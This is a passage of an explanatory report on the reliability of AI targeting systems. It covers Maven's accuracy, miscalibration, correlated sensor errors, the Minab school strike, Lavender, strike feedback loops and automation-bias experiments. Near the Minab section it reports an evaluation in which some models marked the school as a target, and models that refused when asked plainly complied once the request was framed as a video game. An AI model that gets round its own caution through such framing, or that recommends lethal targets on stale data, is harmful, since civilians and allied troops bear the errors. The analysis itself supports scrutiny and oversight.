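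Retraining can repair many of these errors. Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps for *Building the Tech Coalition*. The soldiers had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it within a 90-day development and testing cycle. But the soldiers first had to notice the decline, and developers need correctly labelled examples of the new conditions. One algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Engineers can photograph pedestrians from every angle to train a self-driving car, but they have few pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. Artificial images can fill some of the gap if they vary in the same ways as real ones.

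### Where Maven's 60 per cent comes from

The most widely repeated accuracy figure for Maven is about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Military Times cited it when covering the 2026 war with Iran and credited it to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military with Project Maven* (2024) summarised that report on 29 February 2024. Bloomberg reporter Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that she watched a demonstration of MSS at the XVIII Airborne Corps in about 2023, before her magazine article came out. The figure is therefore probably from 2023 or early 2024. It predates at least two years of further development, so it is not a measure of the system US forces used against Iran.

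The accuracy figures also cover a narrow task, which The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* describes as identifying a tank in various kinds of imagery. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports that the figures came from tests and that the human analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps. None of these accounts gives the number of images or indicates whether people and software examined the same ones.

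Accounts also differ on which conditions reduced Maven's accuracy to 30 per cent or less. The Kyiv Independent cites snow, Military Times cites bad weather or poor visibility, and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, cites desert terrain such as western Iraq. Bloomberg may have mentioned several conditions, and each outlet may have picked one. The low figure is better evidence that performance depends on surroundings than of Maven's exact accuracy in any of them.

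If 60 per cent is the share of tanks that Maven found, it measures sensitivity and leaves out the false-positive rate, which an operator would need to estimate the danger to friendly troops. The same omission may explain two conflicting accounts of Maven's first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate after a week of combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. These can both be true if, for example, a video contains 100 real people and vehicles and 10,000 bushes, rocks and shadows. An algorithm that finds 80 of the real objects and mislabels 1 per cent of the rest produces 80 correct detections and 100 wrong ones, so more than half of its detections are wrong.

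A correct detection does not establish which side an object belongs to. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If he was right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and would have passed a test of vehicle detection, but the error was in treating the vehicle as hostile.

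Some of Maven's developers expect such software to reduce friendly fire. One team member, who had witnessed a fratricide in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" because it could have recognised patterns that people missed. He may be right about that case, but nobody seems to have run an algorithm on the original data. He also claimed that a machine "can't be worse than a human", but on the tank test the machine did 24 percentage points worse than people.

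### Confident and wrong

Operators could allow for a weak model if its confidence scores showed when it was likely to be wrong. A well-calibrated model's scores do show this, because about 90 per cent of the labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. Engineers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle, then tested it on data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. His account does not give the number of images or show how accuracy varied with confidence.

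An error of this size would also distort a target list. Under the invented scoring rule from the first section, a launcher with a priority of 10 and a confidence of 90 per cent scores 9. If the confidence matched the true accuracy of 25 per cent, the launcher would score 2.5 and rank below the supply truck at 2.85.

A classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong label because of how it calculates its final percentages. An image classifier typically gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a model has classes for an enemy launcher, a truck and a radar, and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The standard conversion raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the enemy launcher's share of the total is 94 per cent. The model has to divide the percentages among the same three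 classes when it processes an allied launcher of a type it has never seen. If that launcher looks more like an enemy launcher than a truck, it can receive a similar score. Some detectors score each class separately and can give every class a low score, but their training doesn't guarantee they will do so for an unfamiliar object.

Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing the raw scores by a constant before the conversion. Dividing by two would lower the launcher's share from 94 to 74 per cent without changing the label. They choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled test images. If those images show dry ground, the constant may be wrong for snow. Small Wars Journal suggests showing operators a margin along with the score, such as "92% confident with ±15% calibration error based on training distribution". This would discourage blind trust in a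 single number, but a margin calculated from training data would not have revealed the Air Force model's error of 65 percentage points.

A model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason, which researchers call shortcut learning. If most of the enemy launchers in the training images stand at the edge of a wood and most of the allied ones stand on concrete, a model can separate them by background alone. It will do well on test images from the same collection but label an allied launcher hostile when its crew parks beside trees. The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines could mean that the model relied on dusty ground, or only that it had trouble finding people against foliage. To tell these explanations apart, engineers can place the same person or vehicle on different backgrounds and check whether the label changes.

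### Why a second sensor may repeat the mistake

Combining sensors should catch some of these errors, and it works best when the sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose a camera model and a radar model each label 1 per cent of friendly vehicles as hostile, and the system raises an alarm only if both label a vehicle hostile. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent, of friendly vehicles. Among 41,000 friendly vehicles, that means about four false alarms instead of 410.

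The result changes sharply if the errors tend to occur together. If two sensors have the same error rate p and their errors have a correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r × p × (1 − p). When r is zero, one sensor's error gives no information about the other's. When r is one, whenever one sensor is wrong, the other is too.

| Correlation between errors | Friendly vehicles that both sensors mislabel | False alarms among 41,000 vehicles |
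|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 126 |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 369 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second sensor still removes more than two-thirds of the false alarms, but operators get 30 times as many as a designer who assumed independence would have predicted. Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more enemy vehicles. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of them and the misses are independent, the two together detect only about 90 per cent.

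Errors in different systems become correlated for ordinary reasons. Thick fog can obscure a target from both a normal camera and an infrared one. Two models trained on the same images have the same gaps, and two systems may check their results against the same outdated list of friendly positions. When an aircraft's transponder fails, as the Tornado's did, no battery in range receives a reply. If one copy of a model mislabels an allied vehicle, the other copies will too, much as similar Patriot radars may have repeated one error in 2003.

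Repeated images from one camera are even less independent. Maven's early software in Somalia assessed each frame of drone video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off. It also marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it, Manson told Hendrix. Averaging over many frames would steady the boxes and remove errors caused by momentary blur. But averaging would not help with an allied launcher that the model has never learned to recognise, because the same model would be processing nearly the same view of the vehicle in every frame.

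The same arithmetic applies to pairing software with a person. If analysts miss 16 per cent of tanks, Maven misses 40 per cent and the misses are independent, only 6.4 per cent of tanks will escape both. Snow or camouflage that hides a tank from the software is likely to make it harder for the analyst to spot too, so the real figure is probably higher.

### Can a system hold back doubtful labels?

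The simplest remedy is abstention, in which the system gives no label when its confidence is below a limit and a person examines the object instead. This works when errors have low confidence scores, but the Air Force model's errors had high ones. If all of its labels had scores near 90 per cent, a limit of 80 per cent would have let every wrong label through.

Out-of-distribution detection tries to solve this by separately measuring how different an object is from the training data. Engineers can, for example, compare the model's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of familiar ones, and flag the new image if it is more distant than 95 per cent of familiar images. This could catch an unusual allied launcher or a strange camera angle. On the first day of snow, however, it might correctly flag almost every image as unfamiliar, and analysts would have to search by hand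 again.

The method also fails on the allied T-72. That tank looks exactly like the T-72s in the training data, so there is nothing unfamiliar to flag.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, with a mathematical guarantee that the set will contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Engineers first take, say, 99 labelled images that the model was not trained on. For each image, they calculate an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct class. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90 per cent of 100 (the number of images plus one) is 90. If this score is 0.65, the system lists every class with a probability of at least 0.35 for each new object.

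If the system gives a new object a 55 per cent probability of being an enemy launcher, 40 per cent of being an allied launcher and 5 per cent of being a truck, it lists both launchers. An ordinary classifier would report only the enemy one. With both listed, the operator can see that the image is not enough to tell them apart.

The guarantee holds for almost any model, even a poor one, but only if the new objects and the 99 test images are exchangeable, meaning that they could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. Snow, new terrain or a new sensor breaks that condition, so the 90 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

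The 90 per cent target is also an average over all objects. If 1 per cent of the objects are friendly, a system could leave the correct label off the list for every one of them and still meet the target by listing the correct label for 91 per cent of the rest. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, but this requires many images of allied vehicles. To promise an error rate of 0.1 per cent for allied launchers and still produce useful lists, they need at least 999 labelled examples of those launchers. Calibrating by class also doesn't protect a launcher type that has no class of its own.

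Some versions of the method can correct for shift. If forests appear in 10 per cent of the test images but 50 per cent of the new ones, engineers can give each forest test image five times its original weight. This requires good estimates of both shares, and it can't correct for snow if the test images contain none. It also assumes that objects that look the same as before have the same correct label, which is false once an ally brings its own T-72s. Other versions adjust the limit after each mistake, but they need prompt and reliable feedback, which a targeting system often lacks.

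When the image is too ambiguous to tell friend from enemy, the remaining option is to collect more evidence. According to Brookings, Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, recommends what he calls "tactical patience", which means waiting or moving an uncrewed vehicle closer for a better view. The force then risks losing a machine instead of killing its own people. This suits a search for parked launchers better than missile defence, where waiting can be fatal.

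## What goes wrong when targets are ranked and recommended in bulk?

A target list can contain serious mistakes even when the software has labelled every object in the images correctly. The record of a building's use may be years old. The score that ranks the building near the top may measure something other than its military value, and past strikes may have distorted that score. When the list is long, staff may not have time to notice these mistakes.

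### Old records and the school in Minab

A vehicle usually gets on a target list because a sensor has just detected it, but a building often comes from a database, and its entry becomes less reliable every year that nobody checks it. If 1 per cent of military sites change use each year, 6.8 per cent of the entries (1 − 0.99⁷) will be wrong after seven years without updates, and 18 per cent after 20 years.

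The 1 per cent rate is invented, but the ages are realistic. In the mid-2010s some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The main American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

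The school in Minab stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Satellite images from the following year showed brightly painted buildings and a football field. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its database entry. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February 2026.

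Targeting staff reportedly used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is odd, because images of that age would date from about 2019, after commercial satellites had photographed the football field. The images may have been older or less detailed than reported, or they may have shown signs of a school that nobody recognised, in which case newer images might not have helped.

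Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the proposed target and remained highly confident that it was military, according to The New Indian Express. They all seem to have started from the same wrong entry, so their reviews offered less assurance than independent checks would have. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted this target. The command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

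The staff were also in a hurry. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the sudden collapse of negotiations had left only days to assess and approve them. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that used to take hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Most of this account comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to reporters. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry and in November 2026 still called it ongoing, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. The main public finding comes from a UN-backed fact-finding mission, which found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at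 Minab and a second site, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's conclusion concerns the legality of the strikes and does not establish what Maven contributed.

That question is still in dispute. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a list that analysts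 compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets.

These accounts are compatible. People made the entry and left it uncorrected, Maven may have fed it into a very fast process, and some staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software had done it. Claude, working inside Maven, reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the reports don't show that the school was one of them. Maven's logs might settle the matter by showing whether the site was already on the list before the software ranked it, and whether anyone opened a recent image of it.

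The same kind of fault could kill the operators' own troops. If allied soldiers move into a captured headquarters and its entry still lists it as an enemy command post, a fast targeting process could lead to a missile strike there too.

### When a score measures the wrong thing

Under the law of war, a building or vehicle is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Cameras can't measure either condition, so a target recommender uses proxies, which are things it can measure or look up instead, such as the type of object, the confidence in the label and the commander's priorities. A launcher that its crew abandoned last week may therefore get the same score as one that is ready to fire.

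Health care provides a well-documented example of how a proxy goes wrong. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. The software used each patient's predicted cost as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients too low. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The cost predictions were fairly accurate, so testing them would not have revealed the problem.

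Ranking also favours objects whose scores are too high. Suppose the true military value of objects follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, and each score equals the true value plus an independent random error with the same spread. The errors average zero over all the objects. But among the top 1 per cent of scores, the average score is 3.8 above the mean, while the average true value is only 1.9 above it. The difference is error, because objects whose scores are too high are more likely to make the list. If the force searches a larger pool and takes only the top 0.1 per cent, the average overestimate grows to 2.4. Commanders who know that the scores are accurate on average can therefore trust the scores of the few objects they see too much.

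Israel's Lavender is the most disputed example of proxy scoring in war. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Abraham also cites a book by an Israeli intelligence commander that suggests clues for such a system, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These are weak proxies in a war, because displaced civilians change addresses too.

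According to the officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counted as a correct answer. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of "Hamas operative". One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one person could have gone through the whole list in about 206 hours.

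The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said the database is not a list of people forces may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The error rate and review time come from the officers' testimony, and outsiders have no records to check either side's claims.

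The army is more open about Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures, and has publicly described it as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that Gospel had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously. His figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

### How strikes can distort the next search

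A force learns very little about the objects it doesn't attack. If it strikes the top 100 of 1,000 ranked objects and 90 turn out to be real targets, the system looks 90 per cent accurate, but the other 900 might include ten real targets or 300. Engineers who train the next version on the strike results have no labels for those 900.

The labels engineers do have may be wrong. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions in the country have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. Airwars relies partly on local reports, some of which could be mistaken. But a model trained on the military's findings would learn to treat many of the strikes with disputed civilian deaths as successful.

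Training on strike results can also create a feedback loop. Engineers use labels from past strikes to update the scores, and the scores determine where drones search next, which leads to more strikes in the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses a similar loop in software that assigns police patrols. It models the process as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day the software draws a ball, sends officers to the matching district and returns the ball. If the officers discover a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour, which makes it more likely to send officers back to that district, where they can discover more crime.

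The same model applies to drones searching two areas. In an invented example, the urn starts with ten balls for the north and ten for the south, and a search finds a target 30 per cent of the time in the north and 20 per cent of the time in the south. If there are N northern balls and S southern ones, each search adds on average 0.3 × N ÷ (N + S) northern balls and 0.2 × S ÷ (N + S) southern ones. Relative to its size, the northern pile therefore grows 1.5 times as fast as the southern one. By the time the southern pile has quadrupled, the northern one has grown eightfold (4^1.5 = 8).

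| Searches so far | Northern balls | Southern balls | Chance that the next search is in the north |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 383 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,267 | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| 2,850 | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| 38,250 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

The table shows the approximate average path, and individual runs would vary around it. If drones searched the north and south equally, 60 per cent of the finds would be in the north, so 60 per cent might be a reasonable share of the drones to send there. The loop pushes the north's share past that figure early and on towards 100 per cent, until the drones almost stop searching the south.

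Even two areas with the same find rate can end up with very different shares of the searches. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one area gets more than 90 per cent because of early luck. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, since the same lopsided searches produce the data.

Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that gives less weight to finds in places the software already searches often. After a find, the software adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other colour's share of the urn. If 80 per cent of the balls are northern, the probability that a search adds a northern ball is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.048, and the probability that it adds a southern one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.032. New balls are then added in a ratio of 60 northern to 40 southern, which gradually returns the urn to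 the correct share. The correction requires an accurate record of how likely each search was, and commanders who override the software's suggestions would change those odds.

The police model also included crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where officers patrol. These reports weakened the loop but did not remove it. In war, sightings by ground troops might have a similar effect.

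In war, unlike in policing, the loop would slow down as finds in the north became rarer, because a destroyed launcher cannot be found again and surviving crews may leave. But false targets do not run out. If analysts record as hostile every vehicle the force strikes, an area full of allied trucks could produce as many "finds" as one full of enemy launchers, and the software would send more drones there.

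Commercial recommenders have the same difficulty. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated users whose choices depended partly on a recommender's suggestions, then retrained the recommender on those choices. The users' behaviour became more alike, but the recommendations did not become more useful. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines the case where recommendations also change users' interests, and reports that continual random exploration and a steadily growing pool of candidates helped to slow the narrowing. A military force could explore by sending some drones to randomly chosen areas. It would find fewer targets at first but would get labels from places its software had neglected.

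No public evidence shows that any military system retrains itself on its own strikes. Accounts of Maven describe people retraining its image models on new pictures and correcting its labels, which is a different process. A slower feedback loop could still form because analysts use damage assessments to draw up the next target list. To find out whether this happens, investigators would need to know which labels entered the training data and how earlier strikes influenced the choice of search areas.

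### More targets, more mistakes

If a list has N targets, a share e of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then N × e × (1 − c) wrong targets remain to be attacked. A list of 1,000 with 1 per cent wrong and reviewers who catch 80 per cent of those leaves two. Suppose more accurate software then produces a list of 10,000 with only 0.5 per cent wrong. If the same reviewers have less time for each target and catch only half of the wrong ones, 25 remain.

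Claims about speed should therefore come with error rates. An official described a fiftyfold gain in speed to Manson. If a force used all of that gain to attack more targets, the error rate would have to fall to one-fiftieth of its previous level to keep the number of mistakes constant. *Maven* supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). "Supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to displaying it on a map, so the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the software caused.

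Somalia is one of the few places where the periods before and after Maven arrived can be compared. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November through Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years on either side of December 2017, when Manson reports that Maven reached a base used by American special forces. The underlying database draws on official statements, news reports, social media posts and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

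| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is uncertain. If the share went from nine of 64 strikes to 31 of 153, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of 17.

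The comparison has no control group, and Maven was not the only change. Earlier in 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military began to use more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

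The two periods add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the minimum of 91 in Airwars' stricter estimate for the whole campaign since 2007. The new analysis probably includes allegations that the stricter estimate leaves out. Comparing the two periods would still be fair if local reporting was equally thorough in both, which is hard to confirm.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that AI's role is almost impossible to isolate, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes, more modestly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this conclusion, but they do not show that Maven made targeting worse, and the looser rules could have masked a real improvement.

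Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published account includes no company figures on Somalia and no Pentagon response. A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules. The military may not have the records for this comparison. When Airwars asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

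None of these figures measures harm to American or allied troops. The Airwars article does include a photograph of survivors of a US strike in Somalia that killed up to 22 friendly fighters on 28 September 2016. That was more than a year before Maven arrived, so people using the older process could also mistake friendly forces for enemies, with disastrous results.

### Would better links and automatic checks help?

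Minab is a strong case for better software. A link between two databases could have shown the analyst's 2019 note to the people who approved the target. The school also had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

Such a check could be useful even with many false alarms, because each one requires only a second look. Suppose five of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 54 targets, four of them real problems. At half an hour each, reviewing the flagged targets would take 27 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. The one outdated target the software missed would be more dangerous than before if staff took the missing flag as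 proof that someone had checked it.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the reports do not give the number of anomalies, the share that were real, or the number of outdated records the functions missed.

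A model that looks only at the images may not catch the problem. Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make the error people made at Minab. In November 2026, for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI gave general-purpose models real satellite photographs of the site and asked them to mark military targets. The photographs, from 2024 and 2025, showed the wall between the school and the compound, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69 per cent). That was double the rate of any other company's model, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

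OpenAI's three models never marked the school when the researchers asked plainly, but they marked it in 28, 41 and 34 per cent of trials when the researchers presented the task as a video game. Recognising the school therefore cannot fully explain why they never marked it when asked plainly, and some of their restraint probably came from caution about the request. Anthropic called its own models' results unacceptable and said that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

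Vals AI's researchers asked the models to find targets, sometimes exactly three, and requesting a fixed number makes a model more likely to return that many. They did not design the trials to measure targeting accuracy or performance in real military workflows. An automatic check could instead search maps, websites and old notes for evidence against a target. The trials are a reason to test such a check on known mistakes, including those involving sites that had changed from military to civilian use, before trusting it.

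Protecting allied troops would require different data. Google Maps may show a school, but it won't show where a patrol stopped an hour ago. The check would need current, time-stamped reports of friendly positions and a rule to look again when a report is old or missing. An empty patch on the map could mean either that no friendly troops are there or that their radio has failed.

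## Does human approval catch the system's errors?

A person who approves each strike can catch some of a targeting system's errors, mainly those revealed by information from outside the system. Commanders and suppliers often respond to worries about AI targeting by saying that a human makes the final decision. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

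To add safety, a reviewer needs independent information, such as a new image or a report from troops nearby, time to examine it, enough skill to recognise the system's typical mistakes, and freedom to refuse a target without fear of punishment. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends similar conditions, including a way to check an output against another source. It also warns that software which merges several analyses into one recommendation can leave the user to decide only whether to trust it.

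### How much independent information is worth

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who has independent information and catches 80 per cent of the errors would still approve 20 wrong targets. A reviewer who sees only the faulty record the system used and catches 10 per cent would approve 90.

The second reviewer may be contributing nothing. Someone who rejected every tenth nomination without looking would also catch about ten errors, but would reject about 90 real targets too, and 10 per cent of the approved list would still be wrong. To judge a reviewer, a commander therefore needs to know what share of correct nominations the reviewer rejects, as well as what share of wrong ones.

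Extra reviewers help little if they all use the same record. Suppose the record contains no sign of 70 of the 100 errors, and each reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of catching each of the other 30.

| Number of reviewers | Errors left if each has a separate source | Errors left if all share one record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 76 |
| 2 | 4 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 70 |

The middle column optimistically assumes that reviewers with separate sources miss different errors. In the right-hand column, the total stays at 70 or above no matter how many people sign off. That column probably describes the specialists who reviewed the school in Minab.

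### What the experiments found

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

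In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described this teammate as extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied the source, the description and whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

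People changed their answers in about 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Reliance on AI may therefore rise as people first learn about it and fall as they learn more.

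These rates include changes for the better, so they do not measure mistakes. Participants had got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Among those who did badly in practice, the accuracy of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice rose with their AI background, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

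For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture. When given AI advice in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the advice was correct, which were about half the total. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the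 public.

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. Military training could explain it, but so could the cadets' choice of a military career or the timing of their test, which they took three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The test was a short survey, with no weapon to fire, no commander waiting and no risk to the cadets' own lives. It could not measure how often people miss something because the system does not flag it, which matters when a target list leaves out a friendly patrol.

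### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. It can also harm operators, for example if a crew dismisses a real missile warning. Kahn and colleagues reported that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public.

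Those figures are probably too high. The researchers wrote that they had selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. There should be far fewer rounds with disagreement. The 44.4 per cent therefore seems to include many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

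The researchers acknowledge the related problem that a participant may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI. The experiment is reasonable evidence that cadets resist wrong advice better than other young people do, but much weaker evidence of how often either group rejects good advice.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system collected accurate data on the airliner's altitude, but the crew reported something different to their captain. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft. The official record does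 not support Kahn and colleagues' account that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

The cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator on the ship detected an IFF signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft at the airport. He had set his equipment to query the area over the airport, and that area stayed fixed unless he moved it by hand.

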